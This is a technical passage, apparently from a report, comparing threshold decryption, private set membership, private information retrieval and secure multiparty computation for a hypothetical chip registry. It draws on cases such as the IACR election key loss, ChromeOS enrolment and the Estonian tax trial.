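The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the leading academic conferences on cryptography, elects its officers with Helios. In its autumn 2025 election, three trustees each had a private key, and the tally needed all three. When voting closed on November 16, two trustees uploaded their decryptions. The third, Moti Yung, had permanently lost his key, so the result could not be decrypted.

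The association had to void the election. Its statement, quoted in Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Yung, an experienced cryptographer whose 1991 work with Rafail Ostrovsky had proposed periodically refreshing shares, resigned as a trustee. The association held the vote again from November 21 to December 20 and announced that two of the three keys would now be enough and that trustees would have written procedures.

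heise online's *WTF* called the new threshold a slight weakening of security, which is correct, since any two trustees can now read the votes. The association had insisted on all three keys to prevent exactly that. In the comments on Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one reader recommended three out of five instead. The table compares the arrangements, on the invented assumption that each custodian has a 2 percent chance of losing its share in a given year, independently of the others.

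| Threshold | Colluders who can read everything | Losses that lock the data | Chance of a lockout in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 5.9% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.12% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.008% |

Requiring three out of five custodians looks better on both counts, but it has drawbacks. Five custodians can form ten different colluding trios, while three can form only one. Someone also has to find five organisations that are independent of each other.

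An association can repeat a vote in a month. The nearest equivalent for a registry would be to order every holder to file its records again under a new key. If the holders had also filed Merkle roots, the regulator could check that the new records matched the old ones. Refiling would work for honest companies still in business, but the records of a company that had gone bankrupt, or had since decided to hide something, might be gone.

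### Custodians in real elections

Threshold encryption relies on custodians acting independently. Benaloh and colleagues looked at how trustees had worked in practice and found that they seldom did so. In Franklin County, Idaho, a system with threshold keys handled 113 ballots in the 2022 general election. The trustees were ordinary citizens who operated devices that officials had given them, preloaded with the software. The election administrator kept the devices in a safe, along with thumb drives containing copies of the keys. Although the county nominally had several keyholders, there was little to stop a dishonest administrator from using the keys alone.

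At the Belgian university UCLouvain, trustees met in person and generated their keys on laptops without hard disks or network connections. They ran a program short enough for outside experts to review on the spot, and the organisers destroyed the boot discs afterwards. Swiss Post, whose system serves Swiss government elections, generates four keys on machines with four different operating systems, so that a flaw in one system does not expose all four keys. The cantons generate further keys, but the teams in charge of the four machines all seem to answer to Swiss Post.

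Benaloh and colleagues also noticed that the public will mostly blame the organisers and their software supplier if a trustee loses a key, which tempts both to keep secret copies of all the keys. A registry's custodians would be organisations with professional staff, so they should be better than volunteers at questioning an odd request. But they might all buy their software from one supplier, and a single hidden flaw in it could then expose every share.

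Benaloh and colleagues suggest relying less on people and more on secure hardware. Sealed processors from several manufacturers would keep the shares, decrypt whatever an administrator submitted, and produce a signed log of every decryption for auditors to check. This design would not prevent improper decryptions, but it would make them much harder to hide. Attackers have repeatedly found ways to extract data from such processors, so the shares would also need to be refreshed often. For a registry, the log seems the most useful part, because it could expose colluding custodians.

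### The key escrow debate

Governments have asked for access to encrypted data through third parties before, and most cryptographers have opposed them. In key escrow, a third party keeps a copy of the user's key so that police with a warrant can read the user's messages. (The escrow for North Korea differed because only North Korea could open its declaration.) In 1993 the United States government proposed putting a chip called Clipper into telephones and splitting each chip's key between two federal agencies.

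Preneel (2026), in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, sets out both sides of the debate over escrow. Police and prosecutors argue that warrants have always given them access to information and that technology should not change this. Opponents argue, as a group of security researchers did in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), that police access makes systems more complex and so less secure, that bad governments will abuse it, and that clever criminals will avoid it. By 2015, even former heads of the National Security Agency publicly opposed escrow.

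Some of these objections are much weaker for a chip registry. Modern messaging software deletes its keys after use so that a later theft cannot expose old messages, and escrow is incompatible with that. A registry's records have to stay readable, so it could not use this protection anyway. It also covers a few hundred companies' equipment rather than everyone's private conversations, and companies already have to tell governments a good deal about what they import and own. Threshold decryption also gives narrower access than Clipper did. An agency that obtained both halves of a telephone's Clipper key could decrypt all of its calls, while the keyholders' partial decryptions of a record open only that record.

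The danger of theft carries over. Preneel gives the example of Vodafone's Greek network, where in 2004 and 2005 intruders listened to the prime minister and about a hundred other people through built-in wiretapping functions intended for the state. The Chinese hacking campaign known as Salt Typhoon later exploited the wiretapping systems that American law requires of telephone companies. Threshold custodians make theft harder because an intruder has to break into several organisations, but a registry of data centres would attract intruders capable of that. The objection about criminals also applies, because a smuggler will not file a record.

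### Maturity and cost

Threshold decryption is decades old and has been used in real elections, but it has no official standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has only begun to collect designs. In *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, Brandão and Peralta (2026) invited cryptographers to submit specifications, open-source code and measurements. NIST aims to build a public body of reference material, but a standard may not follow.

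By late 2026 NIST had listed 60 preliminary entries from three rounds. Most concern digital signatures, and only seven cover the public-key encryption that a registry would need. At least four of those seven use mathematics that, unlike ElGamal's, should withstand a quantum computer. NIST plans to disallow the vulnerable kinds of public-key encryption in its standards by 2035. The call set October 19, 2026 as the deadline for complete submissions, but NIST put off confirming the deadlines until after the last preview talks on October 13. It expects to publish a first report in about 2027.

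Swiss Post's deployed system uses a simpler variation of threshold encryption in which every keyholder must take part, as did UCLouvain's. Benaloh and colleagues note that a dozen lines of code can generate keys for this variation, while a true threshold version needs several rounds of secret messages between custodians and far more code, which even an expert might not want to review during a key ceremony. Because every key is needed, backup copies are the usual protection against losing one. Three trustees around a table can let any two of them decrypt, with no extra mathematics, if each gives a copy of its key to the neighbour on the left.

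No published timing for threshold decryption at the scale of a chip registry appears to exist, so the times here are estimated from the number of operations. A partial decryption takes one modular exponentiation, and a proof that the custodian did it correctly takes about two more. At an assumed rate of 10,000 exponentiations a second on one processor core, a custodian could handle 500 records in 0.15 seconds, and the holder with 120,000 chips could encrypt its whole inventory in under half a minute. Most of the money would go to staff, secure premises and key ceremonies.

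This speed also creates a risk, because two colluding custodians who skipped the proofs could each process all 10 million records in about 17 minutes. Any limit on bulk decryption therefore has to come from the custodians' procedures or from hardware that caps the decryption rate.

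## Private set membership for looking up one chip in a hidden list

Private set membership suits a case where customs officers have seized 500 chips and want to know which country each chip's export licence names. The chip maker is the company most likely to know, because it has a record of every chip it has sold. But customs does not want the maker to learn which chips it has found, and the maker does not want to hand over its customer list.

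### Sending part of a hash

A method that needs little computation partly protects both secrets. Customs hashes each serial number and sends the maker only the first few digits of the hash (a prefix). The maker returns every entry whose hash begins with that prefix, and customs looks for its chip among them. Kim (2026), in *High-Throughput Private Information Retrieval with on-CPU Accelerators*, says that services that check for leaked passwords receive prefixes like this, and points out that a prefix still helps an attacker guess the password.

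With a 16-bit prefix, 10 million chips fall into 65,536 groups of about 153, so the maker learns little from one prefix. It learns much more when customs sends 500 prefixes from one shipment, because the customer who bought the seized chips would match all 500. An innocent customer with 5,000 chips has a chip in only about 7 percent of the groups and would match around 37 of the prefixes by chance, and even one with 120,000 chips would match only about 420. The maker could therefore identify the suspect immediately, and customs would have received about 76,000 entries about other chips.

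### The oblivious hash

An oblivious hash hides the query completely. The hash H(K, *x*) depends on a secret key K, which the maker knows, and an input *x*, which customs knows. Customs learns H(K, *x*) but not K, and the maker does not learn *x*.

*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) sets out the usual protocol. In toy numbers, again using the powers of 8 modulo 103, which repeat after 17 steps, it works like this:

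1. Customs hashes the serial number to one of the powers of 8, say 23.
2. Customs picks a random blinding number, 3, and sends the maker 23^3, which is 13.
3. The maker raises 13 to the power of its key, 5, and returns the result, 81.
4. Customs removes the blinding by raising 81 to the power of 6, because 3 × 6 is 1 modulo 17. This gives 79, which is 23^5.
5. Customs hashes 79 together with the serial number. The result is H(K, *x*), the chip's tag.

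The maker has seen only the number 13. Any serial number could have produced it with the right blinding number, so no amount of computing power would help the maker recover the serial number from it.

The maker computes the tags of all its chips and gives customs a sorted list of the tags. Customs gets the tags of its 500 chips through the protocol and looks for them in the list. It cannot test guesses on its own, as it could with plain hashes, because computing the tag for each guess requires the maker's key.

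A list of 10 million 16-byte tags takes up 160 megabytes. At 10,000 exponentiations a second, as assumed earlier, one processor core would need 17 minutes to prepare the list and 0.05 seconds to answer the 500 queries.

### Returning the licensed country

A small addition lets the lookup return information about the chip. The maker doubles the length of each hash, uses the first half as the tag, and uses the second half as a key to encrypt a short label, which it stores next to the tag. Customs can decrypt the label only if it has the hash for that chip. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) describes a lookup that also gives the asker the label of each matching item.

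*Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (2025) uses a variation in which looking up a listed item returns a value the keeper chose, looking up an unlisted item returns a random value, and the asker cannot tell which it has received. This is useful as a step in a longer hidden computation. Customs would want a plain "not found", so it would need the tags or a few check digits in the label.

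The label could contain only the licensed country. If a chip licensed for Norway turned up in a container bound for another continent, customs would know something was wrong without the maker having named a customer. The label could also include the number of the chip's record in a threshold-encrypted registry. Customs could then ask the custodians to open that one record, so nobody would have to search for it among 10 million ciphertexts.

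### Private information retrieval

Giving every asker a copy of the tags becomes awkward if there are many askers or the list changes often. Private information retrieval (PIR) lets an asker fetch one entry from a list without showing the keeper which one.

The older form needs two servers with identical copies of the list. *IM-PIR* (Mwaisela, Felber and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the list is 00, 10, 01, 11 and the asker wants the second entry. The asker sends one server a random pattern, 1010, and the other server the same pattern with the second digit flipped, 1110. Each server takes the entries marked with a 1 and adds them digit by digit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 is 0. One server returns 01 and the other 11. The asker adds these the same way. The entries both servers included cancel out, leaving 10, the second entry.

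Each server receives only a random pattern, but if the two servers share their patterns, they can find where the patterns differ. For 10 million entries, each pattern would take 1.25 megabytes, though newer schemes compress it to less than a kilobyte.

A single server is enough if the asker encrypts its pattern. To fetch the second of four entries, the asker encrypts the digits 0, 1, 0 and 0 separately, using homomorphic encryption so that the server can compute with them without decrypting them. The server multiplies each entry by its encrypted digit and adds the products. Every product except the second is an encryption of zero, so the sum is an encryption of the second entry, which only the asker can decrypt.

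In both forms, the servers have to process the whole list for every query, because skipping an entry would reveal that the asker did not want it. Preprocessing can avoid this, but in one scheme, Piano, the asker first has to stream the whole list, according to *ZipPIR* (Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum, 2026). A customs service that did so could simply keep the tags and look up chips itself.

PIR fetches an entry by its position, but customs knows only a serial number. Kim describes two solutions. The keeper can store each entry in one of two positions given by public hash functions, and the asker fetches both positions. Or the keeper can sort the entries into large buckets by their hashes, and the asker fetches one whole bucket.

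PIR also does not protect the list. Kim says that his own scheme does not hide the database from the people who query it, and someone who fetches a bucket can read everything in it. A registry would therefore need both PIR and the oblivious hash. If the buckets contained only tags and encrypted labels, customs could fetch a bucket of 300 entries but read only the entry whose oblivious hash it had.

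### The cost of 500 lookups

Kim compared several one-server schemes on a 1-gigabyte list divided into 32,768 buckets of 32 kilobytes. Ten million entries of about 80 bytes would fit in the same space, even with some buckets fuller than others, so the test is about the right size for the invented registry. The table shows Kim's measurements multiplied by 500. It leaves out the oblivious hash, which adds very little.

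| Scheme | Preparing the list | Data sent for 500 lookups | Server time for 500 lookups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePIR | 499 seconds | 349 MB, of which 211 MB is a one-time download | 38 seconds on one core |
| InsPIRe | 28.5 seconds | 244 MB | 18 seconds on 16 cores |
| ReinsPIRe | 101 seconds | 182 MB | 6 seconds on 16 cores |
| AltoPIR (Kim's scheme) | 13.4 seconds | 152 MB | 0.25 seconds on 16 cores |

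AltoPIR is much faster because it answers many queries in one pass over the list and uses the matrix units in recent server processors. Graphics cards are faster still. In *From Lattices to Tensor Cores*, Sabhnani and Wu (2026) reported 8.2 milliseconds and 688 kilobytes per query on a 4-gigabyte list. At that rate, 500 lookups would take about four seconds and 344 megabytes.

A second server does not seem to buy much speed at this size. Mwaisela and colleagues measured about 3 seconds of server time per query on a 4-gigabyte list. If the time shrinks in proportion to the list, 500 lookups in 1 gigabyte would take around six minutes, or under two with the special memory chips they recommend, which raised throughput 3.7 times. (The machines differed, so this is a rough comparison, and two-server schemes do send much less data.)

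The second server also has to belong to a different organisation. Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum think it can be hard to ensure that servers do not collude. Mwaisela and colleagues find the assumption that they don't credible for independent organisations with contracts, audits and separate keys. But a chip maker that uses a second server gives another organisation a copy of its customer list, unless the list contains only tags and encrypted labels.

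Chips change hands often, so update speed matters too. *Gyokuro* (2026), which proposes membership tests inside sealed hardware, calls methods based on homomorphic encryption impractical for large databases and less suitable for lists that change often. Kim's measurements suggest that a chip registry is small enough to avoid this problem and could easily be updated every night. On a 1-gigabyte list, changing one record took 2.6 seconds, changing 64 took 3.4, and preparing the list from scratch took about 13.

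A single customs service with a good internet connection would probably do better without PIR. The full list of tags and labels is about 800 megabytes, so downloading it once transfers less data than about 2,600 separate lookups, and customs would then need the maker only for the oblivious hash. PIR makes more sense for occasional users, such as buyers of second-hand chips or inspectors from many countries.

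### ChromeOS enrolment

The closest deployed system checks the serial numbers of ChromeOS laptops. During setup, a laptop must find out whether an organisation has enrolled it and whether it came with a licence. Google introduced the Private Set Membership protocol for this in Chrome 94 (2021) and published the code. The protocol combines an oblivious hash with homomorphic encryption. Older code from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and ChromeOS, builds the lookup identifier from the laptop's serial number and brand code.

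According to Chromium's *PSM (Private Set Membership) client side* (2023), the server learns nothing about the "sensitive portion" of the identifier or whether the identifier was on the list, and the user learns only yes or no. This wording suggests that the server may see a less sensitive portion. In one part of the code, described in Chromium's *Implement PSM protocol requests (Oprf, Query, Import)*, devices store the answers to avoid repeating network calls that the developers call "very expensive".

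Google still seems to use the protocol, although it is less clear that enrolment depends on it. Chromium's *[enrollment] Migrate AutoEnrollmentController unit tests to USD* records that developers had fully replaced the original enrolment check by version 131, but does not mention whether the new check uses Private Set Membership. The protocol's code was still present in version 141, where Chromium's *psm_utils.cc* (2023) uses it for device reports. Chromium's definitions of the messages between laptops and Google's management server also import the code, so enrolment probably still relies on the protocol. SecurityWeek's *Google Introduces New Open-Source Data Privacy Protocol* reported that, at launch, Google said there was still some way to go before devices used the protocol for general membership checks.

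Google's researchers have since tested a newer scheme on the same task. In Mahdavi, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *InsPIRe*, private device enrolment is one of the main applications. The paper's results, which Docs.rs' *inspire 0.2.0* also lists, cover three sizes of list:

| Devices on the list | Preparing the list | Data sent per check | Time per check on one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 78 seconds | 292 KB | 0.42 seconds |
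| 40 million | 131 seconds | 292 KB | 0.82 seconds |
| 80 million | 241 seconds | 304 KB | 1.4 seconds |

At the smallest size, 500 checks would take three and a half minutes on one core and transfer 146 megabytes. A registry of 10 million chips is half that size and should take about half the time. These are the best figures to use for a chip registry, since the task is to find one serial number among millions.

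However, a laptop looks up its own record, usually once, and cannot download a gigabyte before its owner has logged in, whereas customs would look up other people's chips. That gives the list's keeper more reason to worry about what customs looks up.

### Leaked passwords and unknown callers

Google's Password Checkup warns users if their username and password have appeared in a data breach, without showing either to Google. Kim tested PIR as a replacement for the hash prefixes that some services still use. He put the hashes of 2.07 billion leaked passwords into an 11-gigabyte list, which has about 200 times as many entries as the hypothetical chip registry. On that list, AltoPIR handled 36 times as many checks per second as the fastest existing scheme.

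Caller lookup on iPhones shows that a private lookup can return more than a yes or no, and do so while someone waits. When a call comes in, the phone can ask a company such as Truecaller who is calling without revealing the number. Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy* describes how PIR hides the number while two relays, run by different companies, hide the phone's internet address. Alnaqah (2025) reports in *How We Made Truecaller Finally Work on iPhone* that Truecaller runs the system in production. The phone always sends two queries, one for a single bit that tells it whether to block the call and one for details such as the caller's name and picture. Alnaqah considers answers in under a tenth of a second realistic if the servers keep the whole list in memory.

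To save time, Truecaller divides its list into sections called shards and searches only one per query, so it sees which shard the phone asked for. Smaller shards are faster to search but reveal more about the query. Alnaqah's illustration uses eight shards. If a chip registry did the same, a customer with 5,000 chips would have about 625 in each shard. The shard numbers from 500 queries would therefore give the maker almost no clue to the customer's identity, unlike 500 hash prefixes.

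Phone networks face a problem even closer to that of customs, because they check handsets' identification numbers against a central equipment register. *Privacy-Preserving Identifier Checking in 5G* (Gräfenstein, Köpsell and Zarezadeh, 2025) adapts an existing private set membership protocol so that the network can check a number without seeing it. Unlike Truecaller's design, this one is a research proposal with no reported deployment.

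### A list that nobody can read

A chip maker can already read its own sales list. A central registry covering every maker and holder could not let any one organisation read its whole list, but it could still use oblivious hashing if several custodians each held part of the key.

Each holder would get the tags for its chips by running the protocol with the custodians, then file the tags with encrypted labels. The custodians would see only blinded numbers, and the registry's computer would store only tags and ciphertexts. Customs would get the tags of seized chips in the same way. If one custodian's key is 2 and the other's is 3, customs can multiply their answers to get the same result as with a single key of 5, because 23^2 × 23^3 = 23^5.

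*Pivot* (2026) describes a version that needs only a set number of the keyholders, and lists private membership testing by several organisations among its uses. As with threshold decryption, the keyholders can refresh their shares or replace a member without the 300 holders having to refile anything.

Custodians who colluded and had enough shares to use the key freely could compute the tag of every possible serial number and see which ones were in the registry. For thirteen-digit numbers, this would take a thousand cores about 12 days, or less if the custodians knew the maker's numbering pattern. Anyone who stole both the key and the list could do the same.

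### When the asker lies

Because an oblivious hash hides the query, the registry's operator cannot check whether the query is proper. An official could ask about chips that customs has never seen, perhaps to learn what a particular company owns, or try whole ranges of serial numbers, which a query limit would at least slow down.

The known remedy is to require authorised inputs. An independent authority, such as a court, signs each serial number, and the keeper answers only queries with a valid signature. In the toy example, the court would look at the seized chip, check that 13 is the blinded form of its serial number, and sign 13. The maker would check the signature and still learn nothing about the chip.

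For 500 chips, this adds 500 exponentiations, 500 signatures and 500 signature checks, which should take a computer well under a second. Inspecting the evidence takes people longer. The court also learns the serial numbers, so customs has to trust it to keep them secret.

Truecaller uses a weaker kind of authorisation. Its app gives each user single-use tokens, and the server accepts a query only if it comes with an unused token, which the server cannot trace to a particular user. The token proves that the query comes from a genuine user but does not restrict which number they look up.

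In a registry that combines PIR with an oblivious hash, only the hash needs this protection. Customs could fetch any bucket, but it could not read an entry without a hash the court had authorised.

### When the keeper falsifies its list

A maker that wanted to protect a customer could answer with the wrong key. All 500 tags would then be wrong, and the chips would seem to be missing from the list. To prevent this, the maker publishes 8^5, which is 14, and proves with each answer that it used the same exponent, without revealing it. One proof can cover the whole batch of 500, so this adds little work.

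The maker could also delete the customer's entries. If it has already filed a Merkle root of its list, customs can detect any later change. With 32,768 buckets, each bucket needs a proof of 15 hashes, or 480 bytes, which adds 240 kilobytes to 500 lookups. The Merkle root does not help if the maker left the chips out from the beginning.

A dishonest maker could also exploit PIR by deliberately corrupting one bucket and waiting to see whether customs complains that the proof has failed. A complaint would show that customs had asked for that bucket, and so roughly which chip it had found. *Information-Theoretic Authenticated PIR* (2026) deals with multi-server schemes that prevent this. A limited number of dishonest servers learn nothing about the query, even if they find out whether the asker accepted the answer. The software is not ready for a registry, though. The code for one earlier scheme,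 DEDIS's *Authenticated PIR*, comes with a warning that it is not fit for production and may have security holes.

A customs service that downloads the whole list of tags avoids the problem. It can check the list against the root in a few seconds, before it looks up any chip, so a complaint about a damaged list would not reveal which chips it had seized.

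## Secure multiparty computation for totals and matched transfers

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets custodians calculate jointly on records that none of them can read. They can use it to tell a regulator how many chips all the holders have in total and whether sellers' and buyers' records of the same sales agree, neither of which can be learned by looking up seized chips one at a time.

### Adding three counts

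Suppose three holders have 120,000, 80,000 and 45,000 chips. Each holder splits its count into three shares that add up to the count modulo 1,000,000, which means keeping only the last six digits of the sum. It picks two shares at random, calculates the third, and sends one share to each custodian.

| Holder's count | Share for the ministry | Share for the association | Share for the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
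| 120,000 | 613,402 | 258,117 | 248,481 |
| 80,000 | 90,655 | 771,208 | 218,137 |
| 45,000 | 402,716 | 530,094 | 112,190 |
| Sum, modulo 1,000,000 | 106,773 | 559,419 | 578,808 |

Each custodian adds up its column and announces the sum. The three sums come to 1,245,000, whose last six digits, 245,000, are the total number of chips. Two custodians who compared their columns would learn nothing about any holder, because each holder's count could still be any number, depending on the third share. In a real registry, the modulus would have to be larger than any possible total.

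An encrypted tally gives the same total, but custodians can also use shares for other calculations. Adding the shares is also very fast, since 300 holders would send each custodian a total of only 300 numbers.

### The Boston wage study

Employers in Boston have used a similar sum since 2015. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay. But employers worried about the legal risk of sharing payroll data, and no outside organisation wanted the risk of holding it.

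Boston University offered to run the calculation. *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes the protocol, which employers can use from a web browser. Each employer adds a random number, called a mask, to each of its pay totals. It sends the university's server the masked totals, along with the masks encrypted under the council's public key. The server adds up all employers' masked totals. The council downloads that sum and the encrypted masks, decrypts the masks, and subtracts them from the sum to get the true total. The server releases nothing until at least five employers have filed.

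If the university and the council colluded, they could read every employer's figures. Lapets and colleagues thought collusion unlikely, because both organisations wanted the study to succeed and would be legally liable for a breach. Some employers still insisted on a non-disclosure agreement, although neither organisation alone could learn anything from the data it received. The researchers suggested that a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties would protect employers better. The same terms would make sense in the contracts of a chip registry's custodians.

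About 40 employers took part in 2015 and 70 in 2016. By 2017 there were 114, with 166,705 employees, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reported that the 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations. A total for 300 chip holders would be much the same calculation, so this part of a registry could draw on a decade of practical experience. However, the Boston employers were volunteers and had less reason to file false figures than a chip holder that is breaking the rules.

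### Comparing a count with the limit

Each custodian can add its shares alone, but multiplying two hidden numbers takes cooperation. The product of *x* and *y* includes the ministry's share of *x* times the association's share of *y*, and neither custodian has both. A common solution uses random numbers prepared in advance. The custodians hold shares of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and of their product, *c*. To multiply *x* by *y*, they reveal only *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *y* − *b*, which look random because *a* and *b* are. Then

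*xy* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*,

and each custodian can work out its own share of the right-hand side. For example, if *x* is 6, *y* is 7, *a* is 2 and *b* is 10, then *d* is 4 and *e* is −3, and the formula gives 20 + 40 − 6 − 12 = 42. Every multiplication uses up one set of prepared numbers and requires an exchange of messages.

Checking whether a holder has more than 150,000 chips takes many multiplications, because a random share gives no hint of whether the count is large or small. The holder can help by filing its count as 24 binary digits and splitting each digit into shares. The custodians then compare the count with the limit digit by digit, from right to left, and keep a hidden answer to the question of whether the count is larger. The answer starts as no and changes by two rules:

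- Where the limit has a 0 and the count has a 1, the answer becomes yes.
- Where the limit has a 1 and the count has a 0, the answer becomes no.

Where the digits are equal, the answer stays the same, so the leftmost difference decides the result because the custodians reach it last. With a limit of 5 (101 in binary) and a count of 6 (110), the answer starts as no, stays no at the right-hand digit, becomes yes at the middle digit, and stays yes at the left-hand digit, where both numbers have a 1.

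Each digit takes one multiplication, so the limit check needs about 24 multiplications, while the total needs none. The custodians spend most of the time waiting for messages. Siim's *Sharemind* gives a round trip of 133 milliseconds between Amazon data centres in the western United States and western Europe. At that distance, 24 exchanges would take a little over three seconds, and the custodians could check all 300 holders in the same messages. If a holder's count were a hidden sum of figures from several sites, the custodians would first have to convert the sum into digits, which takes more multiplications.

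### Garbled circuits

Custodians who are far apart can avoid most of this waiting with a garbled circuit, a two-party method that goes back to the computer scientist Andrew Yao. One custodian writes the calculation as a circuit of gates that each combine two binary digits. For every wire, the custodian generates two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. An AND gate has four possible pairs of input labels, so the custodian encrypts the correct output label under each pair and shuffles the four results.

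The other custodian receives one label for each input wire. At each gate, its two labels can decrypt only one of the four results, which gives it a label for the next gate. It works through the whole circuit this way without knowing which labels mean 0 and which mean 1. The custodian that built the circuit reveals only what the final label means.

The two custodians exchange only a few messages, however long the calculation is, but they send more data than they would if they calculated on shares. A common design needs 32 bytes for each AND gate, compared with a few bits on shares. The extra data hardly matters for a limit check, which needs less than a kilobyte per holder, but it becomes a serious burden when matching millions of records.

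### Custodians who break the rules

The methods so far are secure only against semi-honest custodians. A malicious ministry could announce a sum of 206,773 instead of 106,773. The total would then be 345,000 chips, and nobody would know it was wrong.

Protocols with malicious security typically attach a hidden tag to every hidden number. The tag is the number multiplied by a secret key, which the custodians hold only as shares. A custodian that changes its share of a number would also have to change the tag to match, which it cannot do without the key. The custodians check the tags before they accept a result.

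As a rule of thumb, this doubles the work as long as most custodians are honest, because they do each calculation once on the numbers and once on the tags. If all but one might cheat, they also have to check the random numbers they prepared for multiplication. This check can take many times as long as the calculation itself, but they can do it before any data arrive.

Semi-honest security might be enough for a domestic registry, as it is for the Boston study, but rival governments acting as custodians under a treaty would need malicious security. Neither kind of security stops a holder from filing a false count.

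### Matching two lists

To match one seller's transfers with one buyer's, the regulator can use private set intersection, which finds the entries that two lists have in common without exposing the others. In one of the oldest methods, each firm disguises every serial number with its own secret key, and the order in which the two firms apply their keys makes no difference. In toy numbers, again modulo 103, it works like this:

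1. The seller reports two chips, whose serial numbers hash to 23 and 61. The buyer reports two chips, which hash to 23 and 76.
2. The seller raises its numbers to the power of its key, 2, and sends the buyer 14 and 13. The buyer raises its numbers to the power of its key, 4, and sends the seller 93 and 64.
3. Each firm applies its own key to the numbers it has received. The buyer gets 100 and 30 from the seller's list, and the seller gets 100 and 79 from the buyer's.
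4. Both firms send these results to the regulator, which finds 100 in both lists.

The regulator now knows that the second chip on the seller's list has no match, and can ask the seller for its serial number. It does not learn the serial number of the chip that matched, and it cannot test guesses because it has neither key. It does learn the length of the lists. If the regulator needs only the number of matches, each firm can shuffle the other's list before passing it on. *Communication Efficient Multiparty Private Set Intersection from Multi-Point Sequential OPRF* (2025) cites several other designs for counting matches.

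Matching two lists of 10 million chips would take 40 million exponentiations. At the rate assumed earlier, that is 67 minutes on one processor core or about four minutes on 16. It would also require sending roughly 1.3 gigabytes of data. These are estimates based on the number of operations, not measurements. Newer protocols should be considerably faster because they replace almost all the exponentiations with operations that take less computation.

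### Joining two lists

An intersection shows that a chip is on both lists, but not whether the two records agree about it. A private join links records with the same serial number and then computes on their other fields. Suppose a chip maker's list gives the country on each chip's export licence, and the data centres' lists give the country where each chip is now. If the lists were held as secret shares, the custodians could count the chips whose two countries differ without learning which chips are on both lists.

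To match two lists of 10 million records, the custodians can combine the lists, shuffle them, sort all 20 million hidden records by serial number and compare neighbours. Sorting takes about half a billion comparisons, while comparing every record on one list with every record on the other would take 100 trillion. With garbled circuits and thirteen-digit serial numbers, the sorting comparisons alone would require sending nearly 700 gigabytes.

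Statisticians in Estonia have done a join of about this size on real data. They linked over 10 million tax records with more than 600,000 study records to find out whether students failed to graduate on time because they had jobs. Three organisations did the calculation on shares using Sharemind, an MPC system made by Cybernetica. Siim, who works at Cybernetica, gives a processing time of 345 hours. After the project, the company reduced this to 5 hours, mostly by running more of the work in parallel. That is the most useful measured figure for a registry of 10 million chips, although linking tax and study records is not exactly the same task.

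### Matching 300 holders

A registry with 300 holders has 44,850 possible pairs of trading partners. If only firms that traded with each other ran the two-list protocol, the schedule alone would show who supplies whom.

In some many-party versions of private set intersection, the parties pass data around a ring, and in others they all deal with one central party. *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (2025) cites examples of both. However, the standard version finds only entries that are on every list, so it should find nothing across 300 inventories, because no chip should be in all of them.

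A better method uses tags from an oblivious hash whose key the custodians share, as in the lookup for seized chips. For each chip in a sale, the seller and the buyer would each obtain a tag for the serial number and the two firms' names. If both reported the sale, the registry would receive the same tag twice. A tag received only once would mean that the other firm had not reported the chip. Sorting 20 million tags takes seconds. Firms could also file tags for the serial numbers alone, so that the registry could detect two holders claiming the same chip, a likely sign of forgery.

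The registry's operator would still learn from matching tags which firms trade with each other if it could tell who filed each tag. To hide this, the custodians can do the matching on secret shares and reveal only the disagreements.

### The Estonian tax trial

Estonia tested this kind of matching on company invoices. In 2013, the Tax and Customs Board estimated that the country lost over 220 million euros a year in unpaid value-added tax, often because companies failed to declare sales to other companies. The government proposed that companies report their invoices for every partner with whom they traded more than 1,000 euros a month. The board could then compare each seller's report with the buyer's.

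Companies objected that a tax officer could copy the database and take it to a new job in the private sector. The president vetoed the law, partly because it would create a database of "almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues, in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection*, describe the alternative that Cybernetica built as a prototype. A company would split each figure on its invoices into shares and send them to three hosts. The proposed hosts were the tax board, the Estonian Traders Association and a government agency that maintains sensitive registers. They would run three tests without reading the invoices:

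- They would add up what each seller said it had sold to each buyer, and what the buyer said it had bought from that seller. If the buyer's figure was higher, they would flag the buyer, which might be claiming too large a tax refund.
- They would check whether a company's itemised sales made up a suspiciously small part of its declared total, such as less than 30 percent.
- They would flag companies that traded with a company they had already flagged.

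The tax board would see only the risk scores and would then request the invoices of suspicious companies.

For chips, the first test would need to flag a mismatch in either direction, because a buyer that reports more chips than the seller may have received some outside the licensed route. Comparing totals also misses substitutions. If 100 of the buyer's 2,000 chips had different serial numbers from those the seller reported, the totals would still agree. The second test could become a stock check, in which the custodians add a holder's purchases to its opening inventory, subtract its sales and scrapped chips, and see whether the result equals its closing inventory.

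The developers built the prototype in three and a half person-months and tested it on invented invoices from up to 2,000 companies. From these tests, they estimated that processing a month of real data, with 80,000 companies and 50 million transactions, would take ten days on hardware costing about 20,000 euros. The tax board was already processing its ordinary returns in three days.

In addition to speed, the board objected to revealing its fraud tests, which its analysts kept secret. Under MPC every host has to know what it is calculating, so the traders' association would know what made a company look suspicious. A chip registry with an industry association as custodian would have the same problem, since a smuggler who knew the tests could arrange sales to pass them.

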